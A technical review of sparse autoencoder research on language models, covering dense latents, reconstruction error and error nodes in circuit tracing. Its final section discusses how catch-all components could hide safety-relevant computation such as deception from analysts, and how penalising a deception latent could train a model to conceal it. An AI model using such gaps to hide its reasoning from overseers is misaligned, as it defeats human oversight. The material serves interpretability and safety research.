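| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | Latent 15287 in layer 25 is active on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most begin with R |
| Meaningful-word | Whether the current token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | Latent 15089 in layer 2 activates on words that carry much of the meaning |
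| PCA | The first principal component | One antipodal pair lies mostly along this direction and has no obvious meaning |

The classes appear in different layers. Latents for sentence position and parts of speech are common in early layers, and context-binding latents are common in middle layers. Alphabet latents become dense only in the last layer, just before the model outputs a token. The number of dense latents rises in the last two layers.

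The six classes cover less than half of the dense latents. Sun and colleagues suspect that some of the others are noisy mixtures of sparse features. The artefact view may well be right about those, even though it is wrong about the position and first-letter latents.

### Directions that barely affect the output words

To predict the next token, a model multiplies its final residual stream vector by an unembedding matrix, which gives every possible token a score. Some directions in the residual stream have almost no direct effect on any score. Sun and colleagues took the ten directions with the weakest effect and calculated the fraction of each latent's encoder weight that lay within them. The fraction was below 0.2 for 99.6% of the latents in layer 25. Of the remaining latents, 75% were dense, and these made up 40% of the layer's dense latents.

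A direction with no direct effect on the scores can still change them, because the model rescales the vector to a standard length before computing them. Suppose the part of the vector that affects the scores has length 3, and a perpendicular part in a weak direction has length 4. The whole vector has length 5, so after rescaling, the first part is 60% as long as it would be on its own. A score gap of 5 between two tokens shrinks to 3. If those were the only two tokens, the probability of the leading one would fall from 99.3% to 95.3%.

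Sun and colleagues tested this by fixing the residual stream's value along a latent's direction and measuring the entropy of the predictions, which is higher when probability is more spread out. Some nullspace latents changed the entropy much more than 50 randomly chosen latents did, and latent 14325 had by far the largest effect. Ablating it and its partner lowered the entropy. The effect became much smaller when they froze the rescaling factor.

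The model therefore seems to use this direction to control the scale of its output, much as an attention head can use an attention sink. Other nullspace latents had a negligible effect on entropy, and Sun and colleagues speculate that some of them track attention sinks.

### Latents whose meaning depends on the text

Context-binding latents stay active over long stretches of text, and activity often switches from one latent in a pair to the other when the subject changes. They seem to represent different things in different texts. When a language model tried to explain latent 7541 from examples in a single text, its explanations were specific, such as childhood trauma or the band Greta Van Fleet. With examples from several texts, they were vague, such as "Lists or enumerations of related items or concepts".

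To test whether these latents influence the model, Sun and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B the beginning of a text and collected the phrases on which each latent of a pair had been active. They generated one completion normally and two more with the residual stream pushed toward a different latent each time. A second language model then judged which latent's phrases each completion resembled more, or called the answer unclear.

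For some pairs, steering reliably changed the judgement in the intended direction. With one pair in layer 13, 81.5% of the changes were in that direction. For the eleven best pairs, the judge called 2.4–5.1% of completions unclear when it saw phrases from the same text, and 53.1–79.8% when the phrases came from other texts.

Almost any latent would show some increase, because phrases from other texts are about other subjects. A latent with a fixed meaning should be less affected, so running the same test on a few well-understood latents would show how much of the increase comes from context-binding. Sun and colleagues don't rule out that the latents represent some fixed but very abstract property. The steering results are stronger evidence that the model uses these directions, whatever they mean.

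### Penalising dense latents

*Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* proposes a penalty that depends on how activation frequencies are spread, as well as on their average. It has the form

$$\lambda\sum_i f_i\left(1+\frac{f_i}{f_0}\right)$$

where $f_0$ is the frequency at which the second term catches up with the first. With $f_0=0.1$ and $\lambda=1$, a latent that is active on half of all tokens costs 3, while fifty latents that are each active on 1% cost 0.55 in total. The penalty removed most dense latents and made reconstruction slightly worse. An automatic interpretability score, weighted by how often each latent was active, stayed about the same or improved.

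One commenter objected that dense latents might be the axes of a real dense subspace. Splitting them into narrower latents would then move the SAE further from the model's own features, even if interpretability scores went up. The researchers agreed this was plausible and described the penalty as an idea for others to build on. They also argued that an ad hoc training method is fine as long as the evaluation measures what people care about, but the commenter doubted that automatic interpretability scores measure this.

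The evidence from Sun and colleagues supports the objection. If the model tracks its position in every paragraph, banning dense latents won't remove that information from the activations. The SAE then has to spread it over narrower latents or leave it in the reconstruction error.

Ordinary sparsity rules already break up some general concepts. *A is for Absorption* (2024) calls a feature the parent of another if it is present whenever the other is, as "noun" is for "dog". An SAE could represent "dog" with two active latents, one for nouns and one for dogs, but it uses only one by building the noun direction into the dog latent. The noun latent then doesn't activate on "dog" or on any other noun that has its own latent. *a bunch of matryoshka saes* says that standard SAEs lose general concepts such as parts of speech in this way, and predicts that Matryoshka SAEs will preserve them better.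 A stronger penalty on frequent latents would probably make the problem worse.

### A separate path for dense structure

Deng, Jin and colleagues, in *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, gave dense structure somewhere else to go. They suspected that activations contain a small dense component that the model needs but that sparse latents represent badly. To absorb it, they added a linear path beside the SAE. Leaving out constant offsets, the reconstruction becomes

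$$\hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+UVx$$

The matrix $V$ turns the activation into $r$ numbers, and $U$ turns those numbers back into a vector. All $r$ numbers can be nonzero on every token without using any of the sparsity budget. For layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, Deng and colleagues set $r$ to 24, about 1% of the activation's 2,304 dimensions.

The path reduced the number of dense latents by up to 84%. At the same level of sparsity, it also improved the sparse latents on two tests, in both BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs. The first test, sparse probing, measures how well a few latents can detect a concept. The second, targeted probe perturbation, measures whether removing the latents for one concept leaves other concepts unaffected.

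The absorbed component consisted mostly of the top principal components and a few outlier entries. Removing it did far more damage to the model than the alternatives that Deng and colleagues tried:

| What they removed | Next-token loss, relative to normal |
|---|---|
| The component absorbed by the path | 7.5× |
| The top 24 principal components | 2.8× |
| The 787 sparse latents most aligned with the component | 2.9× |

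They also tested topic classification on MMLU, a set of exam questions on many subjects. Removing the absorbed component cut accuracy from 98.7% to chance, while removing 2,048 topic-related latents from a sparse dictionary hardly changed it.

The loss figures show that the model depends on the component, but not how much information the component carries. If the normal loss was 2.5 nats, a plausible value for ordinary text, multiplying it by 7.5 gives 18.75, whereas guessing uniformly among Gemma's 256,000 tokens gives only about 12.5. A model that does worse than uniform guessing is confidently wrong, which suggests that the removal pushed later layers far outside their normal range. Replacing the absorbed component with its average, as in the earlier test of massive activations, would show how much of the increase in loss comes from losing a constant.

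The gap between 7.5 and 2.8 is also puzzling, because the path's directions are nearly identical to the top 24 principal components. Either the small differences in direction matter a lot, or the two interventions removed different amounts of the activation. The second is possible because a learned linear path doesn't have to be a projection, so its output can be longer or shorter than the activation's own component in those directions.

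The topic result is better evidence that dense latents carry information, since a constant can't distinguish one topic from another. But a classifier trained on intact activations could fail just because the removal shifted its inputs. Retraining the classifier after the removal would be a stronger test, because it could then find any topic information that remained.

If the path does contain the topic information, this is over-absorption, as in the patent topic models. A question's topic is the sort of information people want SAE latents to represent.

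### Bypassing the largest direction

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) uses a much narrower path that carries only the first principal component. In the middle layers of the ten models they studied, massive activations made that component account for 70–99.9% of the variance. They subtract the component, train a TopK SAE on what remains and add the component back to the reconstruction.

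Without the bypass, the SAE rebuilds this component from dozens of latents that are only partly aligned with it. Suppose the component has a value of 100 and two latents point at mirror-image angles to it, each with a cosine similarity of 0.316. If both latents have a value of 158, each contributes about 50 along the component, and their perpendicular parts, about 150 each, cancel. Removing one latent halves the value along the component to 50 and leaves the other latent's perpendicular part of 150 uncancelled.

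Removing such a latent can therefore damage the model badly even if the latent represents nothing on its own. In four models, removing only the sideways part reproduced 88–100% of the damage. In five models, an average of 43.5–48 of the 50 latents that seemed most important by this measure had no match in another training run, compared with 19–27 of a random 50. (These latents aren't always dense. In Llama 3.1 8B, they activate almost exclusively on the BOS token.)

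With the bypass, the share of the top 50 latents that matched between runs rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the affected models. Putting the SAE's reconstruction into the model also did up to 44% less damage. But the match rate across all latents stayed between 44% and 68%, so the dominant direction explains only some of the disagreement between SAEs.

A penalty on the size of latent values had a similar effect. In the example, the values of two partly aligned latents must add up to 316, while a perfectly aligned latent needs a value of only 100. In GPT-2, the penalty raised the match rate among the top 50 from 6.4% to 94.9%, while changing sparsity and the error outside the first component by less than 1% each. A researcher who helped develop JumpReLU had guessed, in a comment on *jumprelu saes early access to gemma 2 saes*, that such a penalty would also get rid of frequent latents. Delisle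 and Tan measured reproducibility, so this guess would have to be tested separately.

*ReSAE* (2026) subtracts more than one direction. It trains SAEs on what remains of the activations after removing the part that linear maps can predict. In Pythia 1.4B, these SAEs explained less of the variance than ordinary ones but preserved the model's predictions better when they replaced several layers at once.

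### Moved or explained?

For the first principal component, a bypass comes fairly close to an explanation, because researchers already know a lot about where massive activations come from and what they do. Nobody has a comparable account of the 24 dimensions that Deng and colleagues absorbed. The numbers inside their path don't provide one either, since for any invertible 24-by-24 matrix $R$,

$$UV=(UR)(R^{-1}V)$$

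Infinitely many sets of 24 numbers would give the same output. This is the same problem as with the two dense signals, but in 24 dimensions and without a sparsity rule to narrow the choice.

A good argument for separating the component anyway is that information in a small, known subspace is easier to study than the same information spread over hundreds of latents. Researchers can train classifiers to detect topic, position or entropy in that subspace. Sun and colleagues suggest reserving capacity in SAEs for dense subspaces, which is close to what Deng and colleagues built.

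The number of dense latents is a poor measure of whether this has worked, though. A path with $r=2{,}304$ could copy the whole activation, leaving no dense latents and nothing for the SAE to reconstruct. Increasing $r$ from 1 in steps of 1 would show when the dense latents disappear and when topic information enters the path. If the dense latents disappear first, a narrower path could remove them without absorbing the information that the SAE's latents were meant to represent.

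## Reconstruction error in sparse autoencoders

Even with AuxK or a parallel dense path, an SAE leaves some reconstruction error, $e=x-\hat x$, which is too large to ignore when researchers use the SAE inside a running model. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) cites an experiment in which Gao and colleagues replaced an activation in GPT-4 with the reconstruction from an SAE with 16 million latents. GPT-4 then predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. If an analyst also removes a latent, they can't easily separate the effect of the removal from the damage the SAE has already done.

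Analysts therefore usually add the error back. If they remove latent $i$, which has the value $z_i$ and the decoder direction $d_i$, the model receives

$$x'=(\hat x-z_i d_i)+e=x-z_i d_i$$

Removing latents is now the only change, and if the analyst removes none, the model behaves exactly as it normally does. But $e$ contains everything the SAE missed, with no latents to label it. Behaviour that the analyst tries to suppress by removing latents can also persist through $e$.

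### How much an SAE misses

The standard measure of the error is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

$$\text{FVU}=\frac{\mathbb E\,\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2}{\mathbb E\,\lVert x-\bar x\rVert^2}$$

where $\bar x$ is the average activation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports values from 0.06 at layer 0 to 0.53 at layer 22 for a set of residual stream SAEs. At layer 22, then, the latents missed more than half of the variance.

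A low FVU can also hide a large error. If one direction holds a share $w_1$ of the variance and the SAE rebuilds it almost perfectly, the FVU for everything else is approximately

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}}\approx\frac{\text{FVU}}{1-w_1}$$

Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on Qwen2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the variance. However, about 99.888% of the variance lay along the first principal component, and the SAEs missed about 33% of the rest. The problem is much smaller in Gemma Scope and Llama Scope (a similar collection for Llama 3.1 8B), where the error outside that direction is typically 2–5% larger than the reported FVU.

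Researchers often call the unexplained part "dark matter". *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, warns that papers use this name for several different quantities, so two published figures for "dark matter" may not be comparable.

### Predicting the error

Engels and colleagues tested how much of the error they could predict from the activation itself. They collected about 247,000 activations for SAEs from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, fitted linear regressions on 150,000 of them and tested the regressions on the rest. One regression predicts the error's squared length, and the other predicts the whole error vector:

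$$\lVert e\rVert^2\approx a\cdot x,\qquad e\approx Bx$$

Here $a$ is a learned vector and $B$ a learned matrix (both regressions also have constant offsets).

The first regression explained 70–95% of the variance in the error's size, although it did worse in the first and last few layers. Simpler predictors, such as the number of active latents or the length of the activation, did much worse. The second regression explained 15–72% of the variance in the error vector, and less when SAEs were wider or used more latents per token.

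A simple case shows why the size of the error might be so predictable. Suppose each feature has its own unit direction $y_i$, perpendicular to the others, and adds $s_i y_i$ to the activation $x$ whenever it is present. If an SAE misses two features with sizes 3 and 4, a token that has both gets a squared error of $3^2+4^2=25$. The vector $a=3y_1+4y_2$ predicts this exactly, since $a\cdot x=3\times3+4\times4=25$. On a token with only the first feature, the squared error and the prediction are both 9. Real features overlap and vary in strength, so the prediction is less exact.

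The error vector is predictable in this example too, because $B$ only has to pick out the part of $x$ along the two missed directions. A predictable error therefore suggests features the SAE hasn't learned.

Shrinkage could also make the error predictable. Gemma Scope's reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the original activations, and a matrix that only corrected for this would predict an error pointing in the same direction as $x$. The cosine similarity between the predicted error and $x$ would then be close to 1, but it was about 0.5.

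### Linear and nonlinear error

The second regression splits the error into two parts:

$$e=\underbrace{Bx}_{\text{linear error}}+\underbrace{(e-Bx)}_{\text{nonlinear error}}$$

The share of the activation's variance that remains after both the SAE and the regression is

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}}=\frac{\mathbb E\,\lVert x-\hat x-Bx\rVert^2}{\mathbb E\,\lVert x-\bar x\rVert^2}=(1-R^2)\times\text{FVU}$$

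where $R^2$ is the share of the error's variance that the regression predicts. (The second equality requires an $R^2$ pooled over all entries of the vector. Engels and colleagues average it over entries, so it holds only approximately for their figures.)

Suppose an activation has 100 units of variance, and we compare two SAEs of different widths:

| | Narrower SAE | Wider SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Total variance | 100 | 100 |
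| Explained by the latents | 75 | 82 |
| Error | 25 | 18 |
| Linearly predictable error | 15 | 8 |
| Left over | 10 | 10 |
| $R^2$ of the regression | 60% | 44% |

Engels and colleagues found that widening an SAE in the middle layers of Gemma 2, at a fixed level of sparsity, reduced only the linear part of its error. The nonlinear error stayed roughly constant while the width grew by orders of magnitude. In the other layers they tested, the nonlinear error fell somewhat.

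If the pattern continues, making SAEs wider will eventually stop helping. Gao and colleagues had already found that the error seems to approach a constant above zero as SAEs grow, and suspected that activations contain dense structure that sparse latents can't capture. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* treats the cause of this remaining error as unresolved.

Engels and colleagues suggest three sources of error: features the SAE hasn't learned, dense structure in the activations, and mistakes in how the SAE represents the features it has learned. They suspect these mistakes make up most of the nonlinear part of the error. To check whether their method can tell the sources apart, they treated an SAE's reconstructions as real activations and added known amounts of noise. Their estimate of dense structure correlated at 0.98 with the noise added to the activations, and their estimate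 of the SAE's own mistakes correlated at 0.90 with the noise added to its output. However, the method didn't work as expected on sums of random vectors, so it depends on real features being arranged much like SAE latents.

### Do the two parts differ?

Engels and colleagues also found, across 329 SAEs, that the size of the nonlinear error was harder to predict from the activation than that of the linear error. They then trained new SAEs separately on the linear and nonlinear error of one Gemma 2 9B SAE, which they chose because the two errors were about equally large. The SAE trained on nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the one trained on linear error, and its latents scored about five percentage points lower on an automatic interpretability test.

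These differences point in the expected direction, but part of them may follow from the way the split works. If the activation is a sparse sum of features, $x=\sum_i w_i y_i$, then the linear error is

$$Bx=\sum_i w_i\,(By_i)$$

which is also a sparse sum with the same coefficients. An SAE should find it easier to learn for that reason alone, whether or not it contains features that the first SAE missed.

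In a third test, the researchers put the reconstruction into the model and added back one part of the error at a time. Each part improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size. The nonlinear error therefore affects the model's output, even if it contains few undiscovered features.

### Are the errors worse than their size suggests?

In 2024, Gurnee described SAE errors as pathological. In GPT-2, replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction changed the next-token probabilities about two to four and a half times as much as moving the activation the same distance in a random direction. If that comparison is fair, SAEs make systematic errors that are unusually damaging, and a small reconstruction error isn't enough to make an SAE trustworthy.

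A random direction is a weak baseline, however. A model's activations vary much more along some directions than others, and a random step probably goes mostly in directions that later layers hardly use. Engels and colleagues cite follow-up work by Heimersheim and Mendel and by Lee and Heimersheim, who instead moved the activation along the difference between two real activations. With that baseline, the apparent excess damage disappeared.

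Against the better baseline, a step along the difference between two real activations, SAE errors no longer look uniquely harmful. The comparison doesn't show that they are harmless, because such a step changes something the model represents. If SAE errors do about as much damage as these steps, they probably lie largely in directions that the model uses.

### Error nodes in circuit diagrams

Researchers use SAEs to draw circuits, which are diagrams of how a model's latents influence one another and the answer. The sparse feature circuits of Marks and colleagues include an error node for each reconstruction error, along with the nodes for latents. An error node shows how much the error affects the answer but not what the error contains.

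*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* follows this approach. It computes each error on the original prompt and holds it fixed while changing latents. With no latents changed, the model gives exactly its normal output. But a change in an early layer would normally alter later activations, including the parts that later SAEs miss. Because the errors are held fixed, the experiment leaves out any effect that depends on those parts changing.

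Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe Anthropic's attribution graphs, which use a cross-layer transcoder instead of SAEs. Replacing all of a model's MLPs with the transcoder gives a "replacement model" built from more interpretable units. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts. (The researchers left out prompts that the original got wrong or answered with high confidence.)

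To study a particular prompt, researchers correct the replacement model by adding the transcoder's error at every layer and token. They also freeze the attention weights and the factors that rescale the residual stream, so that each unit has a linear effect on the next. The corrected model's output on that prompt then exactly matches the original model's.

Adding the errors guarantees that match, so it is not evidence that the explanation is good. Even a transcoder that always output zero would produce a match, because the error nodes would supply the MLPs' entire output. When Ameisen and colleagues changed the activations in both models, the effects were fairly similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew over further layers.

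An attribution graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active units, the errors and the possible outputs. Each edge shows how much one node contributes to another:

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of its connection to the target. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so any attempt to trace the computation backwards stops there.

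### How much the error nodes carry

A transcoder with 10 million units had an average reconstruction error of 11.5% on the research model, and one with 30 million units had 21.7% on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The share of the computation that passes through error nodes can be larger than these percentages.

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much a graph depends on error nodes. *Completeness* is the share of the nodes' inputs that doesn't come from error nodes, weighted by each node's influence on the output. *Replacement* is the share of the influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt without passing through an error node. In one example graph, completeness was 0.80 and replacement was 0.61, so about 39% of the influence on the output began at error nodes.

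Replacement is lower than completeness because errors accumulate along a path. If each node gets 20% of its input from error nodes, only $0.8^3=51\%$ of the influence remains after three steps. Shorter paths should raise replacement, and cross-layer transcoders shorten paths because each unit can write to many layers. With a separate transcoder for each layer, completeness on the same prompt was almost as high, at 0.78, but replacement was only 0.37. On a different prompt, the average path was 2.3 steps for the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 for the separate ones. Combining those lengths with the completeness scores from the first prompt gives $0.80^{2.3}\approx0.60$ and $0.78^{3.7}\approx0.40$, close to the measured replacement scores.

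Making an attribution graph easier to read leaves out more of the computation. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) examines how Gemma 2 2B names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Its automatic method placed 458 of the graph's 1,182 units into labelled groups, with a completeness score of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53. A version made by hand used only 21 units, and its completeness fell to 0.70 and its replacement score to 0.30. The handmade version is easy to follow, but 70% of the influence from the prompt to the answer runs outside its labelled groups.

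An average score is also a poor guide to reconstruction error on unusual prompts. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for password-stealing malware with scrambled spelling and capitalisation. The model refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. They don't find this surprising, since the prompt looked so unlike typical text, but it is a serious limitation because attackers often write such prompts.

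### Frozen attention

Attribution graphs have another limitation that better reconstruction wouldn't fix. Because the attention weights are frozen, a graph shows what information a head moved between tokens but not why the head attended to those tokens. Ameisen and colleagues say this made the graphs "essentially useless" in many cases.

In one example, a text mentions Aunt Sally and later stops after the word "Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph attributes this to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show how the model picked out that word. In another, the model answers a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the question but omits the step in which the model recognised 1945 as correct.

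Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed this gap four months later. An attention score compares the residual stream at two positions, so it splits into contributions from pairs of latents. If $\hat x$ and $e$ are the reconstruction and the error at each position, and $W=W_Q^{\top}W_K$, then, up to scaling,

$$x_i^{\top}Wx_j=\hat x_i^{\top}W\hat x_j+\hat x_i^{\top}We_j+e_i^{\top}W\hat x_j+e_i^{\top}We_j$$

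Only the first of the four terms consists entirely of labelled parts. If the latents supplied 80% of the relevant signal at each position, pairs of latents would account for 64% of the score.

For the multiple-choice question, the method found heads whose attention depended on a "correct answer" latent on the tokens of each option. Activating that latent on a wrong option shifted the model's answer. The researchers then tried to find out how the model had identified the correct answer, but error nodes hid the inputs coming from the other tokens.

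Kamath and colleagues used a separate residual stream SAE at each layer because the alternatives accumulated so much error that error nodes dominated the graphs. Their method explains one attention score at a time, but softmax makes the scores compete, so the researchers still have to look by hand for reasons why a head did not attend somewhere else.

*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) looks for the relevant directions in the queries and keys themselves. Its breakdown of each attention score shows how much remains unexplained, as error nodes do in an attribution graph.

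### An error that seems to know the grammar

An exploratory study of Gemma 2 2B examined error nodes in a grammar task. After a phrase such as "The girl that the assistants hate", the next verb must agree with "girl", not "assistants". In the circuit for this task, a long chain of error nodes at the last word led to latents for plural subjects at layer 18.

The researchers replaced the last word's residual stream errors with their averages in all but the last two layers. They measured the result with a faithfulness score:

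$$F=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ measures the preference for the correct verb form in the intact model ($M$), the version under test ($C$) and a version with every node replaced by its average ($\varnothing$). The score becomes unstable when the intact model's preference is weak, so the evaluation uses only the 16,433 of 50,538 prompts where that preference was strong.

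Without the errors, faithfulness fell to 0.13. Restoring the normal values of the 25 most important latents in layers 18 and 19 raised it to between 0.75 and 0.85, depending on the variant of the experiment. The model evidently needed the errors mainly to compute those latents. The researchers suspected that the errors held unfinished steps of the computation, which the model spreads over several layers.

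*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* cautions against attributing the errors to structure that spans several layers, because such structure doesn't by itself force an error at any one layer. An SAE at layer 15 only has to rebuild the vector at layer 15, whether or not the computation is finished. The errors might instead contain ordinary features that the SAEs missed, a possibility the researchers also considered.

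A commenter on the study suggested that later layers might fail without the errors simply because they receive activations unlike any in training. Restoring the latents by hand would then bypass the damage. On this view, the errors could matter a great deal without containing any information about grammar.

One of the researchers replied that inserting the errors from a sentence with the opposite subject number pushed the model towards the other verb form. An error that merely kept activations in their normal range shouldn't do that. The commenter agreed this weakened the objection but thought both effects could be present. The commenter suggested repeating the experiment separately with linear and nonlinear error, which would help to distinguish the two effects.

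### Making the error smaller

Choosing the active latents more carefully can reduce the error. Engels and colleagues kept an SAE's decoder but replaced its encoder with a slower search for the best combination of latents. This lowered the total FVU by 3–5% and left the nonlinear part almost unchanged.

The outputs of SAEs on earlier parts of the model worked somewhat better, predicting 4–14% of the nonlinear error but at most about 10% of the total error. The SAE's own reconstruction predicted 50% of the nonlinear error, but this is partly circular because the nonlinear error, $x-\hat x-Bx$, contains the reconstruction.

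Delisle and Tan's bypass of the first principal component cut the error outside that component by 33.9% in Qwen2.5-7B but by only 0.8–4.9% in the other models they tested. The standard SAEs left 12–33% of the variance outside that component unexplained, so most of this error remains with the bypass. Rescaling the activations to have similar variance in every direction cut this error slightly more in Qwen, but raised the total error to 2.4 times its usual value.

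O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs only on medical text, about 195,000 questions with their answers, using layer 20 of Gemma 2 models. These SAEs explained 15–20% more of the variance than Gemma Scope SAEs, which Google DeepMind trained on general text. They also had latents for subjects such as infectious mononucleosis, whereas Gemma Scope's latents on medical text more often tracked words like "often" and "used". The training text can matter for safety work too, since in earlier research that O'Neill and colleagues cite, SAEs trained on general text lacked features for refusing requests, while SAEs trained on chat data had them.

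The remaining medical error was smaller and less linearly predictable, as one would expect if the SAEs had learned many of the missing features. But O'Neill and colleagues also report a higher $\text{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}}$ than for Gemma Scope. They define this as a share of the activation's total variance, not of the error, so the nonlinear error itself had grown, as well as its share of the remaining error. For example, the total error might fall from 40 units to 22 while its nonlinear part rises from 15 to 18. A narrower domain therefore seems to help with features that a general SAE has no room for, but not with the nonlinear error that wider SAEs also failed to remove.

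## Whether catch-all components can hide safety-relevant computation

An SAE's reconstruction error can change a model's output even when no one knows what the error contains. The same is true, to varying degrees, of other catch-all components. This is a safety problem if the contents include something an overseer needs to know, such as a judgement that a request is harmful or an intention to mislead the user.

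### Three conditions for hiding

A catch-all component hides safety-relevant computation from an analyst if it meets three conditions. First, its contents differ according to something the analyst cares about, such as whether a request is harmful. Second, the model's output depends on that difference. Third, the analysis leaves the component out and doesn't find the same information elsewhere.

Evidence that a component holds information and evidence that the model uses it must concern the same part of the component's contents. Suppose a component holds a constant of 100 plus a small value that is +1 for harmful requests and −1 for harmless ones. A probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, can read the small value, and setting the component to zero ruins the model's output. Both tests come out positive, but the model might use only the constant. The register tokens described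 earlier may work like this.

Swapping the component between two inputs tests both conditions at once. Take inputs $A$ and $B$ that differ in harmfulness, and let $m$ measure the output, for instance as the probability of a refusal. If $c$ is the component and $r$ is everything else in the model's activations, the effect of the swap is

$$\Delta=m(r_A,\,c_B)-m(r_A,\,c_A)$$

The constant is 100 in both terms, so only the small value can make a difference.

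### Omission and concealment

An analyst can overlook computation in a component even if training did nothing to hide it there. This is hiding by omission, and a more thorough analysis can fix it. Concealment is more serious because training has moved the computation to a part of the model that the analysis doesn't cover, so a better analysis might work only until the next round of training.

Researchers normally train an SAE on a finished model, so the model's loss can't depend on the SAE's dead latents, dense latents or reconstruction error. Training would favour moving computation into them only if results from the analysis fed back into the model. A developer might, for instance, penalise a model whenever a latent for deception is active. The penalty would fall whether the model became less deceptive or represented deception in a way that didn't activate the latent. Choosing between finished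 models by their results on an SAE-based audit would create a weaker pressure in the same direction.

First-token sinks and register tokens are part of the model, so training shapes them directly. But ordinary training shapes them to lower the loss and does not reward them for being hard to interpret.

### What analysts leave out

Researchers often train SAEs without the first token. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained the more than 400 SAEs in *Gemma Scope* without BOS, end-of-sequence or padding tokens, and also excluded these tokens when measuring the SAEs' performance. Delisle and Tan report the same exclusions for Gemma Scope 2 and Llama Scope. In their study of reconstruction error, Engels and colleagues dropped the first 200 tokens of every 1,024-token context because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily.

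There is a practical reason to exclude sink tokens. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs for GPT-2 without any activations whose norms were more than ten times the median. These SAEs reconstructed ordinary tokens as well as standard SAEs trained on all activations. But when Delisle and Tan replaced GPT-2's activations with the reconstructions at every token, its next-token loss was 5.32, compared with 4.11 for the standard SAEs. An SAE trained this way is usable only if the analyst does not replace the large-norm activations.

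Qwen Scope, another public collection, excluded extremely long activations without giving a cut-off. Delisle and Tan tried cut-offs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median length, and each cut-off removed about 0.8% of activations in the early and middle layers. Their contexts were 128 tokens long, so this is roughly one token per context, probably the first. Including those tokens raised the FVU of one SAE at layer 7 from 0.24 to 1.02, which is worse than always guessing the average activation.

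Leaving out a fixed BOS token loses no information about the text, because causal masking stops the token from attending to the text that follows. Other special tokens can hold a lot of information about the text. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported on probes for harmful intent in prompts to a Gemma 2 chat model. A probe that read only the marker at the end of the user's turn did about as well as their best method, which used the whole prompt. They suggest that the model gathers information about harmfulness at that marker. Gemma Scope doesn't list the marker among its exclusions, but an analyst who drops every special token in a chat would lose the information it holds.

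The clearest documented practice for dense latents is to prevent them from forming. Smith and colleagues designed the penalty on frequent latents, described earlier, to suppress latents active on more than about 10% of tokens. Sun and colleagues argue against such penalties.

Average interpretability scores can also hide dense latents. Suppose an SAE has 131,072 latents, about 60 of which are active on a typical token. If 100 latents are each active on 30% of tokens, they account for about 30 of the 60 active latents but less than 0.1% of all latents. The average score over all latents would hardly change if nobody could interpret any of the 100. Smith and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting a score that weights each latent by how often it is active.

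Excluding some latents can also improve an analysis. Delisle and Tan removed latents partly aligned with the first principal component, 0.7–3.9% of live latents, from their ranking of important latents. They tried to switch a model's choice between "is" and "are" by changing five highly ranked latents. Excluding the aligned latents raised the success rate from 0% to 9.0% in GPT-2 and from 0% to 31.9% in Pythia 1.4B.

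Researchers also prune latents that are dead or nearly dead. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) lists an activation frequency below one in a million among its criteria for pruning. Over the billion tokens of training text, a latent just under that limit would activate almost 1,000 times. Delisle and Tan counted a latent as alive only if it activated on more than roughly one token in 1,000. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call latents that never activate on the evaluation data "wasted capacity". That is a fair judgement of an SAE's efficiency on that data, but it doesn't show how those latents respond to unusual inputs.

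Pruning a latent moves its contribution into the reconstruction error:

$$x=\hat x+e=(\hat x-z_i d_i)+(e+z_i d_i)$$

A shorter list of latents therefore leaves more of the activation unexplained.

### Needed by the model, but possibly empty

The massive activations behind attention sinks show why the conditions need separate tests. These activations dominate the first principal component in the middle layers of many models. Delisle and Tan replaced that component's value with either its overall average or its average at the same position in other texts. The table gives the next-token loss.

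| Model | Unchanged | Overall average | Average for the position |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.93 | 4.73 | 3.93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.60 | 4.61 | 2.60 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 2.97 | 3.38 | 3.27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.58 | 8.44 | 4.44 |

All four models need this component, but GPT-2 and Llama need only a value that depends on position. For most purposes, an analyst can therefore safely treat the component in those two models as fixed at each position, though an average loss could still miss a rare exception.

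Replacing the component with its average at each position undoes only about two-thirds of the damage in Qwen and about a quarter in Pythia, so the models use something about it that varies with the text. This might just be which tokens become sinks, since averaging by position weakens the spike on sink tokens and adds a bit of it to ordinary ones. Replacing the component with one fixed value on all sink tokens and another on all ordinary tokens would test this. If the loss returned to normal, then only the location of the spikes would matter.

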